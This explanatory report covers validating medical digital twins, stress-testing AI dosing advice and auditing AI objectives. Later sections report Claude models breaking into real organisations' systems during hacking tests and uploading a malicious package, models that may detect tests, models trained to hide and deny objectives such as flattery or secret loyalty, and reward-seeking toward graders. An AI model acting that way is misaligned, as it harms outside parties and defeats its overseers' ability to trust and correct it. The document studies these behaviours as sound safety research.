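The workshop examined how real decision-makers may ignore a result they dislike. The aircraft study left this out, and its simulated pilots always obeyed the collision warning after a fixed delay. A doctor who runs a stress test can guard against this problem by writing down, before she sees the results, which ones would make her reject the dose.

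## When can the simulation's verdict be trusted?

A stress test might find that the AI's dose seriously harms the patient's digital twin in 8 of 10,000 simulated nights. That result applies to the patient only as far as the twin behaves as he would. Somebody has to establish in advance how closely the two match, because the doctor can't do it in the minutes she has.

### Checking the twin

*Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (Pathmanathan, 2024), a set of slides for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), distinguishes verification from validation. Verification means checking whether the programmers implemented the model correctly and how large its numerical errors are. Validation means checking whether the model accurately represents the real world. A twin that reads micrograms per minute as micrograms per hour fails verification,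 even if its physiology is good. A twin that runs in one-hour steps also fails if it misses a ten-minute fall in blood pressure while the pump is off. A tester can catch this second fault by shortening the steps and seeing whether the results change.

Validation needs real measurements, preferably from patients whose data were not used to build the twin. Uncertainty quantification means estimating how far the twin's predictions could be from the truth, and testers can check these estimates too. If a twin gives ranges meant to contain the next day's lactate 90% of the time, about 90 of every 100 ranges should contain the measured value.

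Stress tests depend heavily on such ranges. Suppose the twin predicts an average blood pressure of 62 with a standard deviation of 4, and harm begins below 50. If the errors follow a bell curve, the twin's estimate of the risk is about 0.13%, because 50 is three standard deviations below the average. If the real standard deviation is 6, 50 is two standard deviations below the average and the risk is about 2.3%, or 17 times as high. The twin's central forecast is right in both cases, so a test of its average accuracy would not detect the problem.

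The area under the curve, a popular score for medical models, would miss it too. It measures only whether a model ranks high-risk patients above low-risk ones, so halving every patient's estimated risk leaves the score unchanged. *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions* (Li, Li and Li, 2026), a review of research on heart pumps, criticises the field for relying on this score.

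They also warn that medical records mix up different times. A nurse draws a blood sample at one time, the result reaches the ward later, and someone may enter it in the record at yet another time. A twin that treats the result as known from the moment the nurse drew the blood can appear to predict a deterioration that the doctors had already noticed. Like the timing flaw in the sepsis programs, this fault can go undetected in a test on other patients' records.

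Even a good validation result covers only the use tested. Yang (2026), in *Digital Twins for Clinical Development*, describes several uses of models that predict how patients in a drug trial would fare without the drug. In one, researchers still randomly assign patients to the drug or a control group, and use the predictions only to adjust for differences between patients. If the predictions are poor, the trial loses some precision but its result remains valid. In another, the predictions replace the control group, so any error in them becomes an error in the estimated benefit. Suppose the model learned from older records and predicts that 40% of untreated patients will die, when only 35% would die with today's care. A useless drug would then appear to save five patients in every 100. As Yang points out, the trial's data couldn't reveal this error, because the trial has no untreated patients.

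The intensive-care twin that Li, Qi and colleagues built has a similar limit. Their results support using it to forecast vital signs under the care doctors ordinarily give. They don't show that it can predict what would happen if a doctor gave far more vasopressor than usual, which a stress test of an unusual recommendation requires.

### What regulators ask for

FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) now share a guideline for models, including AI models, used to produce evidence in drug development. FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026) was published in June and is not binding. EMA's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026) took effect on 23 July.

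Under this guideline, a developer first states the question and the exact role the model will play in answering it, which regulators call the context of use. The developer then rates how much the decision will depend on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. These two ratings determine the "model risk", and a riskier model needs stronger evidence. The developer must verify the code, validate the model and show that the model and its data are adequate "for each intended use". The guideline encourages validation on independent data, which it describes as sometimes essential. The developer should also assess how far the results depend on the model's assumptions.

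FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) bases model risk on the AI's influence over a decision and the consequences of a mistake. In one example, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and an AI alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying under observation for 24 hours. Both factors are high, so the model risk is high. In a second example, an AI checks how full drug vials are, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch. A mistake would still be serious, but the extra measurement reduces the AI's influence, so FDA rates the model risk as medium.

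Before a hospital argues in the same way that its doses carry less risk because a doctor reviews each one, it should measure how often its doctors overrule bad advice. The shared guideline defines influence as the intended weight of the model's results, but people can give AI advice more weight than intended, as they did in the heart-sound experiment.

None of these documents sets a threshold that a digital twin must meet before it is used at the bedside. FDA's November 2023 device guidance, which Pathmanathan presents, applies to models built from physical or biological principles. It could cover a twin made from equations for blood flow, but it excludes models that learn only from data, such as the one Pickard and colleagues trained on patient records. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which proposes testing them on benchmarks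 and then confirming the results in clinical use. The paper requests comments and creates no requirements yet.

A hospital can't rely on another project's approval alone either. According to National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026), FDA keeps a database of alternatives to animal testing and cautions that a method isn't generally approved just because it appeared in an earlier review.

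### Testing a policy in the simulator that trained it

A policy is a rule that chooses an action for every state a patient might be in. Developers often train a policy in a simulator, and may then evaluate it in the same simulator. Li and colleagues argue that this evaluation measures only whether the developers' work is internally consistent.

Their review covers pumps that take over some of the heart's work. As the heart recovers, doctors gradually reduce the pump's support, which they call weaning. Reducing it too early can leave the patient without enough blood flow, while waiting too long prolongs the risks of the device. The review found three studies that built a twin, simulator or learned policy for such pumps, two by Sun and colleagues and one by Tumay and colleagues:

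| Study | Data | What the researchers built | How they validated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, 2024 | 211 patients, 43,814 half-hour series | A simulator of how blood pressure responds to the pump | Predicted some points in each training batch from others, with no held-out patients or outside dataset reported |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | Number of patients not reported | A twin of the circulation, for comparing policies | Compared the twin's forecasts with those of simpler models, and compared the policies inside the twin |
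| Tumay and colleagues, 2026 | 379 patients, 65.5 hours each on average | A policy for weaning | Tested the twin's forecasts on held-out patients, then estimated the policy's value inside the twin |

Tumay and colleagues kept 20% of their patients for testing, so they have real evidence that their twin forecasts well. But those patients received the support their doctors chose, not what the policy would have chosen.

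A hypothetical example shows how a twin could pass such a test and still predict good results for a dangerous policy. Doctors reduce support when they see that a heart is recovering, so patients on low support tend to do well. If the data don't fully capture what the doctors saw, the twin may learn that low support itself improves outcomes. Its forecasts for held-out patients will still be accurate, because doctors treated those patients in the same way. A policy trained in this twin will learn to cut support early for everyone, including patients whose hearts are not recovering, and the twin will predict excellent results.

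Developers can make this less likely by penalising a policy for relying on parts of the simulator where data are scarce. Tumay and colleagues similarly kept their policy close to treatments that the data support. This makes the policy more cautious but doesn't test it independently. The randomised trials in the review can't do so either, because they compared ways of starting support, not ways of reducing it. Nobody had yet run any of the systems alongside real care, even in shadow mode.

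One person searched for and selected the studies in the review, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they may have favoured work that fits their argument. They also note that nobody has tested their proposed remedies on heart pumps. But the point about circularity doesn't depend on a complete search, because a study's design shows whether the policy was trained and evaluated in the same simulator.

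If the doctor tests the AI's dose in the simulator that trained the AI, a pass is only weak evidence that the dose is good, because the AI had every opportunity to learn to do well in that simulator. But she should worry if the dose fails even there.

### Why the best-looking option looks too good

A simulator can overrate a recommendation even if its errors are random. Suppose that 20 treatment plans are equally good, and that the simulator's score for each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. Some plans will score too high and others too low, and the plan with the highest score will usually have a large error in its favour.

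For errors that follow a bell curve, the highest of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above zero. The apparent winner therefore looks about 3.7 points better than it is (1.87 × 2), although there was nothing to choose between the plans. The more options there are, the larger this selection bias becomes:

| Equally good options | How much better the winner looks than it is |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points |
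| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 points |

A sepsis program that picks one of 25 doses every four hours can follow about 244 million sequences in a day. The simulation would make the same errors on many of them, so the bias won't grow as fast as in the table, but a powerful optimiser could still find many errors to exploit.

Usually some plans really are better than others. If their true values also vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest-scoring of 20 plans will on average score 5.3 points above the typical plan but actually be only 2.6 points better. Choosing it is still sensible, but half of its apparent advantage isn't real. A doctor weighing that advantage against a known side effect could easily make the wrong choice.

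Four times as many simulation runs would halve any error from random sampling, and the bias that comes with it, but wouldn't correct a mistaken model of the heart.

Scoring the winner again on data that played no part in the choice can remove the bias from its score. If the 20 plans are equally good, the winner's average advantage on the new data will be zero. But the bias returns if the developers test all 20 plans on the new data and again pick the best.

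A second simulator works in the same way if its errors are independent of the first one's. If the errors have the same spread and a correlation of ρ, the second simulator will on average overrate the winner by

ρ × 3.7 points.

About 1.9 points of the bias remain with a correlation of 0.5, rising to 3.4 points at 0.9, where the second simulator will seem to confirm the first. Training the second simulator on different patients makes chance errors more independent, but it doesn't help with a cause that affects both groups, such as doctors responding to signs that nobody records.

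### Checking advice against past records

Held-out patients' records can't directly show the effect of a dose those patients never received. But some past patients will have received the dose the AI would have recommended for them, and researchers can look at how they fared. Off-policy evaluation uses such records of other people's decisions to estimate how well a new policy would have done.

The patients who match aren't typical, so the method gives each one an importance weight. For a patient treated over several periods, the weight is

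w = Π [ probability that the AI would choose this dose / probability that the doctors would choose it ],

where Π means multiplying the ratios for all the periods. Suppose the AI always recommends a high dose for a certain kind of patient, but doctors gave it to only one such patient in 20. That patient gets a weight of 20, because she stands in for 19 others whom the doctors treated differently. A patient who received a dose that the AI would never choose gets a weight of zero. The estimated result of the AI's policy is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes.

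With very unequal weights, a few patients can determine the answer. The effective sample size measures this:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw².

Suppose ten patients match the AI's policy, nine with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 20. The effective sample size is 29² / 409, or about 2, so the ten patients give roughly as much information as two equally weighted ones. The heavily weighted patient accounts for 69% of the total weight. If she lived, the estimated survival rate is at least 69%, and if she died, it is at most 31%. Li and colleagues want researchers to report the effective sample size with every estimate, since a survival rate alone doesn't show how few patients it depends on.

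The longer treatment lasts, the fewer patients there are whose doses match the AI's advice throughout. If doctors have an 80% chance of choosing the AI's dose in each four-hour period, about 262 of 1,000 patients will match for the whole first day (0.8⁶), but only about 18 will match for three days (0.8¹⁸). If the chance is 50%, about 16 will match for one day and almost certainly none for three. Past records therefore provide less evidence about an AI the more its advice differs from what doctors already do.

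If no doctor has ever given the recommended dose to a similar patient, the formula divides by zero and there is no matching outcome to weight. Any predicted result is then a model's extrapolation. Researchers can overlook this when they average over many patients, because those for whom the AI recommends something new drop out of the calculation. The estimate then describes only the remaining patients, whose results may look reassuring. Li and colleagues argue that an AI should abstain in such cases. A doctor who still wants to consider the dose should at least know that no similar patient has received it.

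Off-policy evaluation also needs to know how likely doctors were to choose each dose, which researchers have to estimate from the records. If doctors gave high doses to patients who looked sicker than their recorded measurements suggested, the weights will be wrong. "Doubly robust" methods combine the weights with a model that predicts outcomes, and can tolerate errors in one of the two. They also become less reliable as the AI's choices differ more from the doctors'.

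*A Generative Patient Digital Twin for Sequential Treatment of Oropharyngeal Squamous Carcinomas* (Yu, Hirpara and colleagues, 2025) describes a digital twin built from the records of 676 patients with throat cancer. The researchers note that off-policy estimates tend to vary widely, and consider it more straightforward to simulate the effects of an AI's proposed treatment. Their twin predicted 22 of 25 clinical variables better than the simpler methods they compared it with.

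But a twin learns from the same records. In Yu and colleagues' data, 398 patients had radiotherapy with simultaneous chemotherapy as their first treatment, ten had surgery alone, and four had only the preliminary treatment that usually comes before radiotherapy. The twin can forecast outcomes for any of these. Off-policy evaluation shows the shortage of data as a tiny effective sample size, but a simulated outcome looks equally definite whether 398 patients or four received the treatment.

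### What would have happened on the other dose

Saying that a dose saved a patient means that he would have died on the alternative, but no one can observe both outcomes. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) separates the claims of this kind that data can test from those that always depend on an assumption.

Data can test claims about groups. If researchers randomly assign patients to a higher or a lower dose, they can compare the twin's predicted survival rate for each dose with the real one. They can do the same for subgroups, such as patients with weak hearts, if there are enough of them. But even a perfect match leaves open what would happen to individuals. Suppose that 70% of patients survive on the higher dose and 60% on the lower. These rates are compatible with two very different possibilities:

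| Out of 100 patients | If the higher dose harms nobody | If it harms many |
|---|---|---|
| Would survive on either dose | 60 | 30 |
| Would survive only on the higher dose | 10 | 40 |
| Would survive only on the lower dose | 0 | 30 |
| Would die on either dose | 30 | 0 |

In the first case, the higher dose saves 10 patients in 100 and kills none. In the second, it saves 40 and kills 30. A trial of any size would give the same two survival rates in both cases, so it can show only that the dose kills between 0 and 30 patients in 100. Information that helps distinguish the patients the dose saves from those it kills could narrow the range, but a twin that gives a precise figure within that range has added an assumption.

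This affects the earlier comparison of two doses on the same 10,000 simulated nights, on seven of which only the AI's dose failed. Researchers could in principle test each dose's failure rate on groups of patients, but they could never test the figure of seven, because it depends on how the twin connects a patient's response to one dose with his response to the other. We can reasonably assume that the pump would have stopped at the same moment on either dose, but it is less obvious that a heart that tolerated one dose would have tolerated the other. The seven nights can still show how harm might occur, but the doctor shouldn't read them as a count of patients the AI's dose would kill.

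Testing the average effect takes great accuracy too. Laudy shows that if a twin's predicted outcomes for each treatment are within a margin ε of the truth, its estimate of the average effect on survival can be wrong by up to 2ε. A twin that is within 5 percentage points for each dose could be wrong by 10 points about the difference between them. The two strategies in the vasopressin trial differed by about one point, so a twin would have to predict survival to within half a point for each to be sure of detecting the difference.

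Often researchers can check the twin only on the treatment that patients received, and must assume it is about as accurate for the alternative. Laudy considers this assumption plausible when the treatments are similar, such as two doses of one drug, and when the data include some patients on each. It is doubtful when the alternative is new or works through a different mechanism. Researchers can look for problems by comparing the twin's errors on each treatment, or by checking its estimated effect against a randomised trial. They can also simulate two identical placebos, which should give the same result.

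Small errors also accumulate from hour to hour over a whole night of treatment. Researchers can test the twin's predictions for each hour, but Laudy points out that this doesn't test the complete sequence.

### Simulated people

A twin of a ward needs nurses who respond to alarms and doctors who accept or overrule the AI, as well as patients, and a simulated nuclear crisis needs an opposing government. Language models can play these parts, but evidence of how closely they resemble real people is limited. Laudy cites Argyle and colleagues, who reproduced patterns in survey answers, and a large study by Peng and colleagues, in which simulated individuals predicted various kinds of behaviour in their real counterparts with an accuracy of about 0.75.

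How good a given accuracy is depends on the question. If three quarters of people give the same answer, a program that always predicts that answer is right 75% of the time without using any information about the individual. Errors also add up when a scenario depends on several decisions. If each prediction has a 75% chance of being right and the errors are independent, all five predictions in a chain will be right only 24% of the time.

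A tester can sometimes run a stress test without predicting how a particular person will behave. To find out whether a dose is safe if the nurse responds late, the tester can simulate delays of two, ten and thirty minutes. It is harder to assign probabilities to those delays. Where someone has measured how people behave, the tester can use those figures instead of a language model's prediction. For example, the physicians in the mock intensive-care room stopped 83% of the extreme doses, so a simulated doctor who stops all of them would make the AI look safer than it is. No comparable measurements exist for a government that believes it is under nuclear attack, and a model's success in predicting survey answers is poor evidence that it can predict how that government would respond.

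### When the AI can tell that it is in a test

A dose that an AI has already recommended stays the same when a doctor simulates it. But to simulate a whole night, the patient's digital twin needs new doses from the AI as its simulated condition changes. The result then applies to a real night only if the AI would choose the same doses for a real patient in the same condition.

A program that sees only blood pressure, lactate and a few other numbers has little to distinguish a simulated patient from a real one. A language model that reads a full medical record might pick up on nurses' notes that all sound alike, or a patient with no earlier medical history. Anthropic's research on reading internal activity suggests that Claude sometimes represents a situation as a possible test without writing this down. This doesn't necessarily change what a model does, but if it does, better performance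 in the simulation may not carry over to real patients.

Mistaking a real environment for a simulation can also be dangerous. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Anthropic explains there that the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The models were also running without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its released products, which is normal in such tests.

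In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents. It still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic also commissioned METR to investigate independently.

These incidents don't show that the models would have behaved better if the testers had told them the truth. Testing that would require giving models the same task with a true description and with a false one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions. False information about the surroundings may therefore be only part of the explanation.

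The incidents show that developers can be wrong about whether a simulation is sealed and may not find out promptly. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's automated search of 141,000 transcripts initially missed the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others. For a hospital, the obvious precaution is to make sure that software running in the twin cannot send an order to a real infusion pump, whatever anyone has told the AI.

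The hospital can also test whether the label matters by giving the AI the same patient record several times, sometimes described as a simulation and sometimes as a live case, and comparing the doses. This won't detect subtler clues in the simulated records themselves. Shadow mode avoids those clues because the AI receives live data from real patients, and it has no indication that its doses won't be given to them unless somebody tells it.

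## How can an auditor find out what an AI is optimising?

A dose recommended by an AI can pass every simulated stress test and still serve the wrong goal, because a simulation counts only the harms its designers included. To find such faults, auditors have to establish the AI's objective, which is the quantity it optimises. They can read a written objective and check what it leaves out. If the developers keep the objective secret, auditors can try to infer it from the system's choices. Training can also give a system aims that nobody intended, and auditors have to search for those separately.

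### When cost stood in for need

US health systems use algorithms to choose patients for extra care, such as help from a dedicated team of nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used. Unlike most outside researchers, they had access to the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective, as well as the patients' later medical records. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs. No dataset records need directly, so the developers used cost as a proxy (a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about) and trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs over the following year.

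The algorithm predicted costs well. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, for example $5,147 and $4,995 a year at the median score. But at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, which only the top 3% of patients reached, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. With the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, probably because they had poorer access to care and less reason to trust it. Because the algorithm predicted cost, it underestimated how ill Black patients were, even though it did not use race as an input.

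To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the enrolment threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health disappeared. These simulated swaps raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new algorithms that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each one ranked highest:

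| What the algorithm predicts | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could defend any of the three, since each predicts the other two outcomes reasonably well. Yet the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first to the last. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable measure.

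Doctors did not make up for the bad proxy. The health system asked them to consider patients with fairly high scores for the programme, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. If patients had been picked at random from those with the same scores, 18.3% would have been Black, a difference that could be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

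The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried predicting a mixture of health and cost. At equal scores, this reduced the number of excess active chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with White patients, from 48,772 to 7,758, or by 84%. New York regulators also took up the case and wrote that the program significantly underestimated Black patients' health needs, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*.

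In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, Obermeyer (2024) said that many of these biased algorithms were still in use, and that many developers describe cost predictors as measures of "health needs". He proposed that public health programmes pay only for algorithms whose developers state openly what they predict, and that those predictions be tested on independent data. Such testing does not require access to the algorithm's inner workings, and it may not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a method that identified cost as the biased target using the records of 1,024 patients.

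Auditors need a more direct measure of the goal to compare with the proxy, such as the diagnoses, blood pressure readings and blood tests that Obermeyer and colleagues had. To check what 90-day survival leaves out as an objective for sepsis treatment, a hospital would have to find out how its patients live after they go home. If it records only who survived, it cannot detect what the objective leaves out from its own data.

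### Goodhart's law

The cost algorithm only ranked patients, but a program that chooses treatments can do more damage because it can act in ways that raise the proxy without helping the patient. According to Goodhart's law, optimising a proxy can make it a poor measure of the goal.

Suppose a sepsis program earns its reward for raising blood pressure. Under ordinary care, patients whose blood pressure recovers tend to do better, so this seems a sensible proxy. The program can nearly always raise the pressure further by giving more vasopressor, but too much of the drug can leave parts of the body without enough blood. In the invented figures below, each unit of dose d adds 8 points to the proxy and does harm equal to d², so the true benefit is 8d − d²:

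| Dose | Proxy | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 12 |
| 4 | 32 | 16 |
| 6 | 48 | 12 |
| 8 | 64 | 0 |
| 10 | 80 | −20 |

If doctors had never given a dose above 4, their records would show the proxy and the benefit rising together. An auditor who checked only those records would approve the proxy, and the program would then choose a dose of 10.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites evidence that optimising a proxy can harm the real goal in practice. Gao and colleagues found that optimising a proxy more strongly first improved performance on the real goal and then reduced it. Skalse and colleagues proved that optimising a proxy can lower the true reward unless strong conditions hold. Auditors therefore need to know what happens to the proxy and the goal at the extremes an optimiser would reach, as well as how closely the two correlated in past data.

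Developers can make a proxy harder to exploit by combining several measures, as the developers of the vasopressin program did. The weights on these measures then become part of the objective, so auditors have to find them out too.

### Working backwards from choices

If the weights are secret, auditors can offer the system a choice between treatments and work backwards. The usual model describes each option by a list of features, φ, and assumes that the system scores it by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. With w for the list of weights, the score of option A is w·φ(A). Choosing A over B then implies

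w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) ≥ 0.

Suppose that treatment A gives a patient a 0.80 chance of survival and a 0.30 chance of living independently after discharge. Treatment B gives 0.75 and 0.60. A system that cares only about survival has weights (1, 0) and picks A. A system with weights (0.7, 0.3) picks B:

| Weights (survival, independence) | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.75 | A |
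| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.75 | 0.735 | A |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.65 | 0.705 | B |

Option A scores 0.05 higher than the other option on survival and 0.30 lower on independence, so a system picks A only if its weight on survival is at least six times its weight on independence. If the weights add up to 1, the weight on independence is at most 1/7, or about 14%.

One answer therefore rules out most weightings but leaves many. For example, (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) both fit a choice of A. To separate them, the auditor could offer A against a treatment with a survival chance of 0.79 and an independence chance of 0.50. A system with the first weighting would still choose A, and one with the second would switch. If the system chooses A again, its weight on independence is at most 1/21, or about 5%.

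Everyday recommendations are often much less informative. If one dose is better for both survival and independence, every system that values both will choose it, so an auditor could learn nothing about the weights from thousands of such cases. More generally, infinitely many objectives can lead to the same behaviour. Doubling all the weights changes no choices, and weights of zero are consistent with any behaviour because they make the system indifferent between all options. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) notes the same problem with human values, since people can do the same thing for different reasons.

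A system's choices also depend on its predictions. Suppose the system with weights (0.7, 0.3) wrongly predicts that B gives only a 0.60 chance of survival. It will score B at 0.60 and A at 0.65, choose A, and appear to give little weight to independence. The auditor can avoid this error by stating the outcomes in the question, if the system accepts questions in that form. If it accepts only patient records, she has to find out separately what it predicts.

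### A driving test for objectives

Auditors may not need to know the exact weights. A driving examiner checks whether a candidate drives acceptably, without trying to learn everything about how the candidate thinks. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to AI. It counts an AI as exactly aligned with a person if everything that is optimal under the AI's objective is also optimal under the person's. It also defines a looser standard, which allows the AI's behaviour to fall slightly short of the best possible result, as judged by the person's objective.

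To build the test, the tester lists pairs of options where the person's weights favour one over the other. Each pair gives an inequality, like the one above, that the AI's weights must satisfy. Many of these inequalities follow from others, so the tester can drop them and ask only about the remaining pairs.

Suppose a patient gives survival a weight of 0.7 and independence a weight of 0.3. He prefers B to A, so the choice between them belongs in the test, and a system that weighs only survival would choose A and fail. A system with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 scores A at 0.70 and B at 0.72, so it passes. It should pass if it makes the same choices as the patient in every case that matters. But a system that weighs only independence would also pass, so the test needs a second question, such as B against a treatment with a 0.65 chance of survival and a 0.62 chance of independence. The patient would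 choose B, and a system that ignores survival would choose the other treatment.

Such tests can be short. In a small simulated world with an island surrounded by water, Brown and colleagues needed only two questions to verify any AI that met their assumptions. They also tried the method on simulated driving, with a simulated person whose objective they knew. The best tests classified every AI correctly, and one of these had only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%. Testers have to estimate what real people want because they can't look it up as a list of weights, and the test can only be as good as that estimate.

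The proofs assume that the AI acts rationally on a fixed objective, that this objective is a weighted sum of features the tester also knows, and that the AI's answers to questions come from the objective it acts on. The last assumption is reasonable for a program that calculates a score for each option, but less safe for a language model, which might have learned to give the approved answer in a test. A tester could watch what the AI does instead of asking for its preferences, but Brown and colleagues show that exact verification is impossible from actions alone, since an AI that acts correctly once may act differently the next time it faces the same situation.

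### Estimating what a language model was trained for

Language models do not always make the same choice, so auditors need a version of the method that tolerates inconsistency. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, replace the strict inequality with a probability:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α w·(φ(A) − φ(B)))).

The AI is more likely to choose the higher-scoring option when the difference in scores is larger, and α controls how strongly that difference affects the choice. The method starts with a wide range of possible weights, then updates the probability of each after every choice. The result is a range of plausible objectives instead of a single best guess.

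For the two treatments, suppose that α is 20 and the auditor considers the weights (1, 0) and (0.7, 0.3) equally likely. A system with the first set of weights would choose B about 27% of the time, and a system with the second about 75%. If the system being audited chooses B once, the probability that it has the second set rises from 50% to 74%. If it chooses B in three independent choices, the probability rises to 96%.

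Bou and colleagues tested the method on small and medium-sized language models that they had trained to write less toxic text. The reward came from a program that scores toxicity, so they knew the real objective. The method used pairs of texts, one from the model before this training and one from the model after it, to estimate what the training had rewarded. Its features were the model's numerical representations of the texts.

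The estimated objective ranked the trained model's text above the original model's in 75% of pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and in 77% for one with 8 billion. When the researchers trained models to be helpful instead, it did so in about 73% of pairs for both sizes. These results are clearly better than chance, but the estimated objective is only a rough approximation, since it got about a quarter of the comparisons wrong.

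In a more demanding test, the researchers retrained the original model using the estimate as its reward. They had divided the data into five rounds. With the estimate from the first round, the retrained model avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And", an example of Goodhart's law. With estimates from later rounds, the text was coherent and toxicity fell about as much as it had with the real objective.

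The method can also show auditors when not to trust its estimate. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the estimate became less certain for the resulting texts. This uncertainty distinguished these texts from normal ones quite well (an area under the curve of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance), while a simple toxicity score barely distinguished them.

A narrow range of plausible objectives can be misleading, though. For the smaller model, updating the estimate over five rounds made the range far narrower than estimating it in a single round, but did not improve accuracy on pairs, which was 75% with five rounds and 76% with one. The method also considers only weighted sums of fixed features, so if none of these is right, it can still produce a narrow range around the best of the wrong ones. It estimates what training added by comparing the model before and after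 that training, and a hospital that buys a finished system will rarely have the earlier version.

### Searching for objectives that nobody wrote down

In these experiments, the auditors knew roughly what to look for. Researchers test whether auditors can discover an unknown objective by hiding one in a model and asking others to find it. In Anthropic's 2025 test, four teams investigated a model without knowing what its developers had trained into it. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that the model had learned 52 false claims about which answers reward models score highly. (A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training.) One was that reward models give recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even where it is completely inappropriate. The developers then trained the model to hide these beliefs. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

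*Diff Mining* presents a newer method that compares a model's next-word predictions before and after training. Applied to the same model, it picked out words such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in another of the false claims. It also picked out "AI", the theme that connects all the false claims.

One exercise with one model cannot show how often auditors succeed. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could question each model at length and then make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

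The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside its usual role as a chat assistant. Tools for reading or changing a model's internal activity did less well overall, and one meant to push the model towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%. Some tools produced useful evidence that the auditor failed to use or could not tell from noise.

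Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had hidden the behaviour. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, and hardly at all if those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which of these models a real system with an accidental objective would resemble.

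These rates can show how much a clean audit is worth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has a hidden objective, and an audit would find it 58% of the time. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5%,

assuming that the auditors never raise a false alarm. This is a useful reduction, but far from proof that the system is clean. The assumption is also generous. Every model in AuditBench had something to find, so the success rates do not show how often the auditor would accuse an innocent one. A more capable auditor might find more than Claude Haiku 4.5 did, but a more capable model might also hide its objective better.

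### Models that side with their grader

A model can acquire an unwanted objective without anyone deliberately giving it one. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The developers want the model to learn the task, but it may instead learn to get high scores from the grader. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two objectives produce the same behaviour, so an auditor cannot tell them apart by watching the model.

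Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, test whether a model favours its grader or its users by changing what it believes each prefers. They train two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents imply that the grader prefers one programming style and users prefer another. For the other copy, they imply the reverse. The researchers then give both copies the same programming tasks. If each copy adopts the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is putting the grader's preferences ahead of the users'.

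The measure is the gap

R(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − R(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer f),

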